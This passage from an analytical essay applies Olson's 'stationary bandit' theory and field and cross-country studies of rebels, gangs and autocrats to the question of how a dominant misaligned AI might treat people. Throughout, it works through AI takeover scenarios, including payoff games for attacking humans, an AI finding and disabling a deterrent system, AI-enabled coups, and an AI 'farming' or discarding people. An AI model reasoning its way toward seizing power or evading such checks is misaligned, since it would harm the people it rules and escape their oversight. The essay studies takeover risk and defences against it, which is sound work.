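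If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and people face the same payoffs. So both attack and get 2,000 between them, instead of the 6,000 they would have got from peace. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration, and the result depends only on how the payoffs rank.

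One possible remedy is a law that forbids people to delete an AI but still lets them make it work for them. Salib and Goldstein suppose that the AI then gets 1,500 if it obeys and people get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 from a fight, so there is peace. But if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the law can't work. People would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. They would therefore leave it alone, and it would attack. The AI would also doubt people's promise, because every concession to it leaves them worse off.

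Trade works better because both sides gain. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and they can repeat it for as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized at the start. But the model leaves out discounting, which would put a ceiling on what trade is worth. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but with a discount factor of 0.99 from one exchange to the next, even an endless series is worth only 300. The series is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount factor is above 0.9994.

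Trade would keep the peace between two sides that traded once a year only if they were extraordinarily patient. With daily trade, a discount factor of about 0.8 a year would be enough. Peace through trade therefore requires a flow of trade that is large compared with what an attack would seize, and an AI that could win easily could seize a great deal.

Trade also doesn't guarantee peace, even when the gains are large enough to make peace worthwhile. A side that expects an attack still does best by attacking, since it gets 1,000 if it attacks and nothing if it doesn't. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights for AIs would help by showing that people intended to cooperate.

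They support the argument with evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long record of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But they also describe the wealthy Jewish merchants of Portugal, whom the Inquisition singled out because it could extort their money. The persecution damaged the whole country's commerce, and the king and nobility could do little to stop it. The merchants were very useful to Portugal, but they could not defend themselves, and the Inquisition gained from robbing them. Our position under a dominant AI seems closer to theirs.

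### What remains when one side is dominant

Salib and Goldstein give an example of how the destructiveness of war can favour a settlement. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both would therefore prefer any settlement that gives each more than that.

The same calculation applies to an AI that is certain to win. If the war would still destroy 20 per cent of what is at stake, the AI can expect to end up with 80 per cent, so it would accept a settlement that left people with up to 20 per cent. If it could win while destroying only 1 per cent, it would leave people at most 1 per cent. How much people could keep would therefore depend on how much they could destroy.

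Salib and Goldstein mention an automatic system that would destroy things an AI valued if it took over. This might deter an AI that was powerful but not yet dominant. It would also give the AI a strong reason to find and disable the system before doing anything else, and to accept a generous settlement in the meantime. Once the AI had disabled the system, people would have no way to enforce the settlement.

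People would then have to rely on trade that benefits the AI enough to continue without any threat. Salib and Goldstein think such trade could last a surprisingly long time, provided that the AI is short of computer chips and not of the energy people need to live. They accept that it would not protect people from an AI that could defeat them with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from them. In that case, they write, people would die whether or not they had granted the AI rights.

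Much of their advice is therefore about stopping AIs from reaching that point. They would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped an AI become ungovernable, even if it had not yet caused harm. They also want people to invest in defences, so that AIs still stand to lose from an attack as they get stronger. These measures are meant to preserve a balance of power, so they offer little reassurance to anyone who expects that balance to be lost.

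### Soldiers, officials and consent

No human ruler has been dominant in quite this sense. Even a dictator relies on guards who could let an assassin in while he sleeps. Olson's theory focuses on what subjects pay, but rulers have also needed people to fight for them, run their offices and obey most laws without police watching.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these needs explain much of what is good about modern states. A state that wanted educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Their examples are South Korea and Taiwan, where autocrats invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed within two generations. Soldiers and police also restrain a ruler because they come from the population. They may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, or stand aside while others overthrow him.

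AI could gradually end a government's dependence on its people, even if no AI tried to take over. Taxes on AI companies would replace taxes on wages, so the government would rely less on its citizens for revenue, as oil-funded governments do. Automated weapons would replace soldiers who might disobey, and software would replace officials who might leak or delay. Surveillance could detect a protest before it began. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored the result would have less to fear. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such a state might come to see its people as "potential threats or inconveniences to be managed".

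They expect governments to adopt these systems anyway because they are cheaper and because rival countries will use them. They also doubt that one institution working well would make up for another failing. For example, if the state supported everyone whose job had disappeared, people would be protected from the market, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster route. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. A small group with loyal AI systems could do without those people. A commenter on the online version points out that if the AIs took over a country and handed it to whoever had instructed them, they would at least have proved obedient. The commenter adds that such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned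 AIs to take power for themselves, because its leaders would have to trust the AIs and could hardly use people to control them. A dominant AI that arose this way would take over a state that already worked without human staff.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption could well be wrong, since AI depends on huge investments that mass unemployment or political turmoil might interrupt. People would then have time to respond while governments still needed them. This is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth, but it does not help people under an AI that is already dominant.

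The claim that rulers treat people well because they need them also has exceptions. Stalin's Soviet Union needed millions of workers and soldiers. It taught them to read and gave them doctors, but it allowed them no say in government and killed a great many of them. Governments that needed mass armies had reason to care about the health of young men, but also to send them to the trenches. A dominant AI with robot soldiers would have no reason to conscript anyone. Still, rulers' need for workers and soldiers gave people some means of refusing them. People would lose that means of refusal under an AI that needed neither.

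### The parable of the bees

People might be useful to an AI in some way that neither has yet recognised. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this case with a parable. In 10,000 BC, some learned bees worry that humans, who are becoming powerful, might destroy them on purpose or by accident. The risk is real, but if the bees understood pollination, they would see that humans might one day have good reason to protect them.

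The essay also gives examples of strong species avoiding or ignoring weaker ones. People could probably wipe out most jellyfish, but swimming somewhere else is easier. We pay almost no attention to plankton. The essay says a more capable AI would find it easier to destroy us, but also easier to avoid us or cooperate with us, so greater capability alone is no reason to expect the worst. An AI that wanted more electricity might invent a new source, or share the existing grid to avoid a long conflict.

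Bees are a good example of protection without affection. According to *What does the future hold*, a page from the American sustainable farming programme SARE, families in some parts of the world protect trees with bees' nests and pass them down. But people also tightly control the bees they look after most closely. Beekeepers breed them for convenience, move their hives by lorry, replace queens that perform badly and take honey that the colony stored for winter, often leaving sugar syrup instead. The colony stays alive and productive, which is all the beekeeper needs. The essay accepts that an AI might similarly "farm" people, but argues that domestication need not be a catastrophe, since domestic cats, for example, no longer have to search for food.

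Farmers' need for pollination also protects bees only because other ways of pollinating crops are expensive. Most of the roughly 20,000 species of bee have no beekeeper. When a farmer ploughs up a meadow, the wild bees that nested there lose their home even if the farmer rents hives of honeybees to pollinate the crop. An AI might likewise look after the people it had a use for and clear the land where everyone else lived.

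The comparison with other species is less reassuring than the essay suggests. A count of our present relationships includes only the species that survived us, so it leaves out the moa, a giant flightless bird that people hunted to extinction in New Zealand. Plankton are also a poor model for humanity because they live where we rarely want to build, while people live on land near rivers, farms and power stations, where an AI might well want to build. The essay itself mentions the rainforest species that have suffered from human indifference.

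Its argument that powerful groups avoid damaging fights depends on weaker groups being able to retaliate. Gangs and companies often can, but people under a dominant AI could not. Greater capability may make it easier for an AI to avoid fights, but it also lets the AI do more with land and energy, so the AI gives up more by leaving them to us.

The essay's best examples of cooperation depend on communication. It borrows researcher Katja Grace's idea that people might gladly hire ants to work in tiny spaces if the two could talk. An AI could talk to us, so it would find more uses for us than we have found for ants. It might ask people to collect rare orchids instead of building robots to do it. But the essay also suggests that people could train the AI's robots, as some workers now train their own replacements, and that job would end once the robots had learned enough.

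An AI might also keep people in case they proved useful later. This seems to be the strongest point in the essay, because extinction is permanent and even a very capable AI could be unsure what it would want in a thousand years. But it wouldn't need 8 billion people to keep that option open. A few thousand might be enough, or perhaps frozen embryos and good records.

### Who would be covered

About a quarter of the world's people are under 15 and a tenth are 65 or over. Many others are too ill or disabled to do work that a ruler could tax. An interest in human output would give a ruler only an indirect reason to protect these people.

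Children are an investment. Suppose that everyone's upkeep is 10 a year, and that people between 18 and 63 also produce 30 a year, which leaves the ruler 20. Raising a child to 18 costs 180, and the adult then takes nine years to repay it. A patient ruler who expects to need workers for generations will pay for this. (With these numbers, the discount factor has to be above about 0.94.)

But suppose the AI expects machines to replace all human workers in 25 years. A baby born today would work for only seven of those years and yield 140, less than the 180 spent on raising it. A ten-year-old would cost another 80 to raise and then yield 340. Even without discounting, the AI would pay to raise the ten-year-old but not the baby. Newborns would therefore lose their protection decades before adults did, while human work was still valuable.

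Old people are past their productive years, so a ruler needs another reason to feed them. Grandparents may look after children while the parents work. Workers may also try harder if they expect a pension, though they would have to believe that the AI would pay it. Bismarck introduced old-age pensions in Germany in 1889 partly to win workers away from the socialists, but a dominant AI would have much less reason to worry about what workers might do. Its interest in stability would protect the old and the sick no better than its interest in output, because they are the least able to strike or riot.

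Disabled people who could work with some help would fare better. If a wheelchair and a ramp cost 5 a year and let someone produce an extra 15, the AI would provide them. It would have no such reason to help someone who couldn't be productive with any equipment.

Family ties could extend protection to people who don't work, since workers do worse when they are grieving or afraid for their parents. An AI that needed their work might therefore feed their whole households. It could also use those ties as a threat, feeding a worker's sick father only as long as the worker met a quota. Its choice would depend on whether fear made the work worse. Someone who could not work and had no relatives among the workers would get nothing either way.

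## Field studies of armed groups and gangs

There are few figures on how bandits turn into rulers, because states collect most of the world's statistics. The economist Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, collected some such data in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the government has lost direct control of large areas since the 1990s. Militias, foreign rebels and rogue army units tax people there, and some of them look a lot like small states. In 2017, one group had 2,377 fighters and administrators and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It took a census, collected a monthly poll tax with the help of village chiefs, and charged businesses 10 per cent of their turnover, a rate it set to compete with the government's. It punished theft and sexual offences and had its own logo and anthem.

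### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

Ten surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and their 411 mines, year by year from 1995. They spent a week in each village. Local history specialists, mostly elders and people who knew the mines, compiled one account while the surveyors interviewed six to eight randomly chosen households in private. The specialists and surveyors then compared their accounts at a day-long meeting. This helped catch wrong dates and things people preferred not to mention, though both accounts relied on memory.

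The study relies on the fact that coltan, an ore used in electronics, is much harder to hide than gold. A miner digs about 20 kilograms of coltan in a day, and porters carry it out in sacks of up to 75 kilograms. An armed group can block the path from the mine and take a share of every sack. A gold miner finds at most ten grams on a typical day and can hide it in his clothes or swallow it, so the group would collect almost nothing from a roadblock.

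Both minerals became much more valuable for reasons that had little to do with Congo. In 2000, Sony announced a new PlayStation that needed processed coltan, and the price jumped from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Gold rose later, especially after 2006, as investors looked for a safe investment. Congo produced less than a thousandth of the world's gold and probably no more than a fifth of its coltan. Sánchez de la Sierra could therefore use American prices and compare places with and without each mineral in the same years. Before 2000, armed groups' activity had followed similar trends in coltan areas and elsewhere, so a gap that opened when the price jumped was probably due to the price.

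Fighting increased first. The share of coltan areas that were attacked rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points in gold areas. Then armed groups settled at the coltan mines. Each doubling of the price raised the chance that a group monopolised violence at a mine by about 5 percentage points, and the chances that it taxed output and that it provided security by about 4 points each. The effect was concentrated near airstrips, because coltan leaves the region by plane. Many groups stayed for years after the price fell, while local traders stockpiled coltan in the hope that the price would recover.

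When the price of gold rose, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their money, on average ten hours' walk from the mines. Each doubling of the price raised the chance that a group controlled such a village by about 8 percentage points and the chance that it provided security there by about 10. Since the groups couldn't tax the gold, they sold permits to work in the mines and taxed the village food markets. They also set up offices to collect taxes and, though the evidence for this is weaker, courts to settle disputes.

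In coltan villages, higher prices had the opposite effect on administration. Armed groups there dismantled tax offices and courts, apparently because their members were more useful at roadblocks. This fits Olson's theory but is not reassuring, because the groups did less for villagers even though they had a larger stake in what villagers produced. They did less because the villagers' most valuable product had become easy to take. Gold miners got more administration partly because they could hide their gold. Mines in some other countries use X-ray machines to prevent this, and a dominant AI would presumably be better at detecting hidden output.

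### Were the villagers better off?

There were four broad kinds of group. Village militias were made up of local people. Regional militias had started that way but had spread to places where they had weaker ties. External groups mostly represented foreign ethnic interests. The fourth kind was army units that used their official position to run protection rackets.

| Who controlled the village | Years with a poll tax | Years with security in the village | Years with courts | Households that considered it legitimate |
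|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village militia | 85% | 59% | 49% | 75% |
| Regional militia | 82% | 28% | 69% | 20% |
| Army unit | 46% | 72% | 28% | 69% |
| External group | 80% | 29% | 70% | 17% |

Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare with an index of events that people remember well: cattle purchases, weddings (which are expensive there) and the arrival of new residents. Compared with having no armed ruler, militia rule was associated with a score 0.24 standard deviations higher, and army rule with one 0.32 higher. Under external groups the score was 0.07 lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

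These comparisons could mislead if armed groups choose villages that are about to prosper. Sánchez de la Sierra therefore used a 2003 peace agreement, under which the militias and the largest external group withdrew from most of their villages. He compared the villages they left with villages that had no armed ruler in 2002. He estimated that militia rule raised welfare by 0.71 standard deviations. His estimate for external rule was 0.25, which is again not distinguishable from zero, but it is so imprecise that a fairly large benefit is possible. The method assumes that, apart from removing the rulers, the agreement affected both sets of villages equally. But peace may have helped some villages more than others in other ways, for example by reopening trade.

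Sánchez de la Sierra attributes the pattern to the groups' aims, since militias and the army were at least supposed to serve the population. The table makes this explanation hard to check, because most of the militia result comes from regional militias, which provided village security as rarely as external groups did and which villagers thought almost as illegitimate. The external groups are the closest match to Olson's selfish ruler and to a misaligned AI. They settled, taxed and ran courts as his theory predicts, but the study doesn't show that their subjects were better off than people with no armed ruler.

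### What rebels did when they could no longer tax

The follow-up study, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2025), comes close to a direct test of Olson's claim about time horizons. It examines what happened when the Congolese army drove a settled rebel group out of villages it had been taxing. The rebels belonged to the FDLR, a Rwandan force that had controlled most of the remote district of Basile since about 2005. They collected a poll tax in 94 per cent of their villages and ran courts. The average household paid them 65 dollars a year, probably between 7 and 11 per cent of its income. Attacks by armed groups were half as common in these villages as elsewhere. The same rebels pillaged nearby villages that they did not control, so kindness evidently doesn't explain their restraint in the villages they taxed.

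In 2009, about 22,000 Congolese soldiers and 8,000 United Nations troops moved against at most 4,000 FDLR fighters. The rebels left the villages without a fight and camped in the surrounding forest. The army was spread too thin to protect the villages it had taken, so the rebels could still raid them but could no longer tax them regularly.

Henn and colleagues compared attacks on these villages with attacks elsewhere in the region, before and after the operation. Attacks in the two sets of villages had followed similar trends until then. The Congolese government launched the operation as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so rising violence in Basile is unlikely to have caused it. Afterwards, the share of villages that the FDLR attacked each year more than tripled from 7 per cent. The increase lasted four or five years, until the army had consolidated its control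 and the rebels moved away.

The evidence suggests that the rebels attacked to steal, rather than to take revenge or win the villages back. Raids for plunder account for about 90 per cent of the increase in attacks, and attempts at reconquest for none of it. The rebels chose rich households, with the help of informants in the villages. If they had wanted revenge, one would expect them to have singled out the households of officials or militia members, which they did not do. Of the 51 attacks that 22 former FDLR members described to the researchers, 42 were for plunder. Poverty alone doesn't explain the change well, because attacks did not increase in villages where the rebels could still take money often.

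The rebels had held back before because they could earn more over time by taxing villages than by raiding them. An average raid brought in goods worth 5,465 dollars, while taxing a village yielded about 17,900 dollars a year, or 1,490 a month. Taxing was therefore more profitable for any group that expected to stay longer than 3.7 months. One villager said of armed groups with no such expectation, "there is nothing for them to save".

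This supports Thompson's view that restraint needs only modest patience, but little patience was needed here because there was little to steal. Raiders could take only what they and the villagers they kidnapped as porters could carry. A dominant AI could take the land, the mines and the factories, so it might need a horizon of many years, rather than months, for taxing to be a better choice than seizing everything.

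Villagers had paid more under a ruler with a long horizon, but they had faced much less violence. After the operation, households paid about 40 per cent less in tax and lost about a third less to tax and theft combined. But the share of villages with kidnappings in a given year rose by 23 percentage points from 6 per cent, and the share with rapes rose by 12 points from 4 per cent.

*On the Ends of the State*, an earlier version of the study by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, concluded that armed actors refrain from arbitrary theft "if, and only if" they are secure in their ability to keep taking from people for a long time. The evidence for the "only if" is good, at least for one rebel group and a small number of villages. The evidence for the "if" is weaker, because the operation only shortened the rebels' time horizon. The rebels also lost control of the villages at the same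 time, so their time horizon was not the only thing that changed.

Henn and colleagues contrast the operation with the 2003 peace agreement, which gave rebels places in the national army. Violence did not rise in the villages those rebels gave up, but mutinies and new armed groups multiplied in later years, apparently because rebellion had proved to be a way to get a good position. The comparison is loose because the groups and the period were different. Still, people who tried to weaken a powerful AI without being able to disable it would face a similar danger, because an AI that expected to lose its position soon but could still take things would have the same incentives as the rebels in the forest.

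### A truce between gangs in El Salvador

A ruler can also become more secure when its rivals stop fighting it. In March 2016, the two main gangs in El Salvador, MS-13 and Barrio 18, unexpectedly agreed to respect each other's territory, and the national murder rate fell by nearly half. *Market Structure and Extortion* (Brown, Montero and colleagues, 2024) studies what the agreement did to extortion, the gangs' main source of income.

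The data come from a large wholesaler whose lorries supply shops and pharmacies all over the country. Before delivering in gang territory, the driver stops to meet a gang member and phones the company's security team, which confirms and records the payment. The records cover 51,576 payments between 2012 and 2019. Most were small, and a driver who had to pay typically handed over about 16 dollars a day, roughly half the cost of the driver's labour.

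Brown and colleagues compared municipalities where both gangs had committed murders with municipalities where one gang had committed nearly all the gang murders. The agreement changed little in the second set, because one gang already controlled those places. Extortion payments had followed similar trends in both sets before the agreement. Afterwards they rose by 20 to 25 per cent where the gangs had competed, relative to the second set, and by 35 per cent in the more developed of those municipalities. Gangs fight hardest over the most valuable districts, so extortion was higher where they competed, and a simple comparison between places would have wrongly suggested that competition raises it.

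Extortion probably increased because gangs no longer had to use so many of their members against each other. Arrests for gang threats rose, which suggests that the gangs put more effort into frightening businesses. The wholesaler passed the extra payments on to shops. Medicine prices rose by about 8 per cent, and hospital visits for chronic illnesses that need regular medicine, such as diabetes, rose by a similar amount. Brown and colleagues roughly estimate that the harm from extra extortion cancelled much, and perhaps all, of the benefit from fewer murders.

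Olson expected security to make a bandit more moderate, but these gangs took more once they were secure. Both can be true if the gangs had been too busy fighting to charge as much as they profitably could. The payments were only around half a per cent of the value of an average lorry's deliveries, so the gangs could probably have raised them before trade suffered. The wholesaler was also bound by long-standing contracts and kept delivering, so the study can't show whether higher payments would eventually have driven business away and led the gangs to take less.

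The result also weakens the case for relying on competition between AIs. In Thompson's second game, rivalry protects people because they can move to another ruler. The wholesaler, however, had to pay whichever gang controlled the street. Competition kept payments down only by wasting the gangs' effort, and many people died in the fighting. Rival AIs could also make a truce of their own.

### Why gangs keep order in Medellín

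Gangs in Medellín, Colombia, settle disputes and provide security, even though the state there is strong enough to do both. *Gang Rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) examines why. The usual explanation is that gangs fill a gap left by the state, which implies that more police and better services should push them out.

The leaders of 30 criminal groups gave Blattman and colleagues a different explanation. Their groups made money from drugs, and an orderly neighbourhood gave the police less reason to come in. Loyal residents also helped protect the business.

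To test this, Blattman and colleagues used a 1987 change to the city's internal borders that left some blocks closer to state security than others for the next three decades. Blocks on either side of a new border were presumably much alike at first, so later differences between them can be attributed to the state's presence. Gangs came to govern more on the blocks closer to the state, mainly in neighbourhoods where drug profits could be highest. In an earlier version of the work, Blattman and colleagues also reported an experiment in which the city increased its services in selected neighbourhoods for two years, and gang rule there did not decrease.

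These gangs had a stake in stability more than in what residents produced, but residents still benefited. That is the most hopeful part of the Medellín study for anyone who expects AI to stop needing human work. However, the gangs kept order because they wanted to keep the police out and because residents' loyalty mattered. A dominant AI has no police to fear, so if this explanation is right, it would have less reason to govern well than a gang near a police station.

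### Labour that nobody could replace

The four studies cover changes in what rulers could tax, how long they expected to stay, whether they had rivals and how close the police were. No ruler in these studies gained the ability to do without the people it ruled. Congolese miners dug coltan and gold by hand, and other people carried the coltan out on foot. The FDLR had a few thousand fighters at most, too few to work the mines and farm the land while also holding the villages. Even when the rebels turned to plunder, they kidnapped men to carry the loot. The Salvadoran gangs lived off lorries and shops that other people ran.

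The rebels' long horizon protected people in Basile, but it could have harmed them if the rebels had been able to buy machines that yielded more than the villagers did, just as a patient AI's long horizon harms people when it can buy replacements for them. For coltan, such machines already existed in the industrial mines of Australia, where the world's major supplier was based when the price jumped in 2000. Congolese miners kept their value to armed groups because nobody could bring that kind of mine to a roadless forest in the middle of a war, though a dominant AI might find that much easier.

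## Statistical studies of rulers' time horizons and revenue

Each of the field studies followed a few armed groups. Economists and political scientists have also compared national rulers worldwide, mostly since 1960, to see whether autocrats behave better when they expect to stay in power. These comparisons cover far more rulers, but nothing like a mineral price or an army operation determined how long they reigned, so it is harder to separate cause from effect.

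### Long reigns and secure property

Olson took part in the first large test. In *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*, Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1996) asked whether property is safer under autocrats who have ruled for longer. They could not observe how long a ruler expected to last, so they used the number of years he had already ruled. This is a reasonable substitute early in a reign, because coup attempts become less likely as a ruler stays in power. Between 1948 and 1982, the chance of a coup attempt was 32 per cent in an autocrat's first year, 20 per cent in his second, and below 10 per cent in most years after the sixth.

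The study used six measures of how safe property was. Two were ratings that private firms sold to foreign investors, and others included inflation and bankers' opinions of whether the government would repay its debts. The most original was the share of a country's money that people kept in banks rather than as cash. People keep cash at home if they think the government may seize deposits or that no court would make a bank repay them.

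Within the same country, five of the six measures were significantly better when the autocrat had been in power longer, but the differences were small. In a ruler's 25th year, compared with his second, people kept about 3 percentage points more of their money in banks. One firm's rating was 1.3 points higher on a 50-point scale, and the other's was 1.5 points higher on a 16-point scale.

Two findings fit Olson's theory well. In democracies, a leader's years in office made little difference to how well property was protected, presumably because that depends on courts rather than the leader's patience. Among autocrats, years in office clearly mattered where the legislature had no power, but this pattern mostly disappeared where the legislature had some. This last result is less certain because there were far fewer such rulers. Long-lasting democracies protected property better than any autocracy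 did, but new ones often protected it less well than the autocracies they replaced.

Long reigns may result from good policy rather than cause it. A ruler who leaves property alone may have a richer and quieter country, and so fewer people trying to overthrow him. Clague and colleagues thought it more likely that seizing property prolongs some reigns, because an insecure autocrat can use what he takes to buy his soldiers' loyalty. In that case, comparing long and short reigns would understate the benefit of a long horizon.

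Their tests do not settle whether long tenure or good policy came first. If good policy came first, a ruler's tenure next year should predict this year's property rights better than his tenure last year does. It did not, but tenure rises by one each year a ruler stays, so the two numbers contain nearly the same information. They also tried to predict how long autocrats would last from two facts that their policies could not have changed: their age when they took power and the length of the previous autocrat's reign. These predicted tenure poorly. Longer predicted reigns went with lower inflation, as the theory requires, but also with less money in banks, which contradicts it. The evidence from Congo, where an army and not the rebels' own policies shortened the rebels' time horizon, is stronger on this point than the cross-country data.

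### Long reigns and slow growth

Mobutu ruled Zaire for 32 years, and by the end the country was much poorer than when he started. *The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2012) found that he was fairly typical. In 58 countries in Africa and the Near East between 1960 and 2009, annual growth was about 0.13 percentage points lower for each year the ruler had been in office. After twenty years, that is 2.6 points a year, enough to stop most economies growing. The effect was confined to young states, mainly those that became independent in the 1960s.

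They assume that growth does not affect how long a ruler stays in office, which is surely wrong. But the error probably works against their result, because if rulers lose power when the economy fails, those who survive for decades should be the more successful ones.

This seems to contradict Clague and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things, and the years a ruler has served don't reliably predict how many he has left. A ruler may be short-sighted in his second year because he fears a coup, or in his thirtieth because he is 80. Papaioannou and van Zanden at first suggested that a dictator turns from a stationary bandit into a roving one as he ages. Clague and colleagues had concluded that old age made little difference, since even an 80-year-old American man could expect to live for more than five years.

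Jong-A-Pin and Mierau, in *No Country for Old Men*, found that among dictators from 116 countries, growth fell when a ruler's time horizon shortened, whether through age or political risk. They controlled for fixed differences between dictators, countries and years, so the result does not simply reflect bad rulers lasting longer. But every dictator gets one year older each calendar year, so the comparison can't detect a steady effect of ageing and has to rely on the risk of death rising faster late in life. Old rulers also become ill and tired, which could slow growth even if they cared about the distant future.

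*The dictator effect* (2014), the later, published version of Papaioannou and van Zanden's work, explains the decline in its summary without mentioning horizons. In this account, people around a dictator learn not to bring him bad news, so he makes decisions with increasingly poor information, and long years in power also change his personality. The difference matters for a dominant AI, which would not grow old, so a decline caused by an aging ruler's shortening horizon wouldn't apply to it. It might also suffer less from poor information if it could watch the economy directly instead of asking frightened officials, though people would still have reason to hide things from it.

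### Rulers who might lose power

Olson thought that the prospect of losing power makes rulers worse, but Polishchuk and Syunyaev (2014), in *Ruling Elites' Rotation and Asset Ownership*, describe a way it could make them better. A ruler who owns a lot of property will want courts to protect it after he loses power. Because laws and courts change slowly, he has to look after them while he still rules.

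In Polishchuk and Syunyaev's model, a ruling group protects property fully when its share of assets and its chance of being out of power add up to at least one. Suppose a ruling family owns 60 per cent of a country's assets and is considering a rule that would let whoever governs in five years seize a tenth of everyone else's income from property. If total income is 100 and the family still rules, it gains 4, a tenth of what other people earn. If a rival rules, the family loses 6, a tenth of its own income. On average, the family gains only if its chance of losing power is below 40 per cent.

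In this model, a ruler with no chance of losing power seizes everything, however much he owns. This result weakens Olson's argument less than it seems to, because the model leaves out saving and investment. Output stays the same whatever the ruler takes, so he never has Olson's reason for taking less, which is that people would then produce more.

Polishchuk and Syunyaev tested the idea on 110 countries between 2000 and 2009. In the less democratic ones, property was safer where the people in key positions had changed more often over the previous twenty years. The link was strong where incomes were very unequal and too weak to distinguish from zero elsewhere. Polishchuk and Syunyaev had no direct figures on what rulers owned, so they used inequality as a proxy. The strong result comes from only 23 countries.

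They also used whether the chief executive had been in office for more than six years as a proxy for wealth. Clague and colleagues had treated time in office as a sign that a ruler had a long future, while Papaioannou and van Zanden treated it as a sign that his future was running out. A long reign can indicate patience, wealth, old age, bad information or just skill at staying in power, and this ambiguity is probably the main reason researchers have not agreed on an answer.

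Other studies also suggest that some of the best-run autocracies had replaceable rulers. *Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu, 2007) found that leaders changed more often in successful autocracies than in unsuccessful ones. Their explanation is that the group that keeps a leader in power, such as the top of a ruling party, can dismiss a bad leader if its own position doesn't depend on him. Besley and Kudamatsu chose the successful autocracies by their results, so the finding is better evidence of what those autocracies had in common than of what would happen if a failing one changed its leaders more often.

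Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, distinguished autocracies ruled by one person or a small elite from those in which a party or other institution shares power. In 176 countries between 1961 and 2010, growth averaged 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.31 per cent in autocracies with shared power and 1.37 per cent under personal rule. A difference of one point a year makes a country 64 per cent richer after fifty years. Under most ways of classifying regimes, the gap remained when they compared countries before and after a change of regime and adjusted for earlier income trends. Methods of this kind cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time as the regime.

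Personal rulers tend to have shorter horizons, so the effect Olson described may explain part of the gap. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu connect the gap with some mixture of low private investment, poor public goods and conflict. A dominant AI would be the most extreme kind of personal ruler, although it might avoid some of the usual problems, such as incompetent courtiers and wars with neighbours. But it could still seize whatever people built, and nobody could remove it.

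### Growth without better lives

Property rights and growth show only that a ruler wants his country to produce more. In *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025) investigated whether autocrats who achieved fast growth also cared how people lived. Growth rates vary much more among autocracies than among democracies. If the successful autocrats were simply kinder than the others, health and schooling should vary more among autocracies too.

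The study combined experts' ratings of six things into a score for more than 100 countries in each decade from 1960 to 2019. Three were about results, such as whether everyone had access to good basic healthcare and schooling. The other three were about how leaders made decisions, including whether they gave reasons in public and respected counterarguments. Growth rates varied nearly twice as much among autocracies as among democracies, but the combined scores showed no similar pattern. For any given score, a larger share of democracies than of autocracies scored at least that high.

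Singapore was the only autocracy with one of the twenty highest scores for the 2010s. According to official figures, the economy grew by more than 6 per cent a year in Turkmenistan and more than 5 per cent in Cambodia, but both countries scored near the bottom.

The choice of ratings is open to criticism. An autocrat who built clinics but never explained his decisions would be rated lower for his silence, and respect for counterarguments is close to being part of the definition of democracy. But the ratings for health and schooling don't have this problem, and on their own they varied no more among autocracies than among democracies. Millemaci and colleagues conclude that fast growth under autocrats probably came from the rulers' self-interest. If so, a stake in output has often been enough to make rulers promote growth, but it has seldom made them promote welfare as much as a democracy would.

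### Why autocrats don't seem to tax more

McGuire and Olson's model also predicts that autocrats tax more heavily than majorities do, and this prediction looks easy to check. In the invented country, the autocrat took 50 per cent and a government serving everyone took 25 per cent.

Real countries don't fit this. In a blog post, *An Olsonian puzzle*, the economist Eli Dourado compared 162 of them and found a simple correlation between democracy and larger government. For a country of average wealth, his estimates imply public spending of about 24.5 per cent of national income under a complete autocracy and 37.5 per cent under a complete democracy. Cheibub (1998), in *Political Regimes and the Extractive Capacity of Governments*, had already studied about a hundred countries in the 1970s and 1980s more carefully. Democracies tend to exist in richer countries, which collect more tax under any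 kind of government. After allowing for such differences, he found no sign that either kind of regime taxed more than the other.

One explanation is that budgets don't show everything an autocrat takes. In the invented country, both governments spend exactly a quarter of output on public goods, but the autocrat collects another quarter and keeps it. If he puts that money in a foreign bank account, the two governments will look the same in published spending figures. Autocrats have also taken a great deal without calling it tax, for example by printing money or by forcing farmers to sell their crops cheaply to a state board.

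Real voters also differ from the majority in McGuire and Olson's model. That majority holds taxes down because it earns a large share of the country's income. If most voters are poorer than average, they earn a smaller share and gain more from pensions and healthcare that richer people pay for. Much of a large democratic budget may therefore go back to the voters, so an autocrat's smaller budget doesn't mean that he is more restrained.

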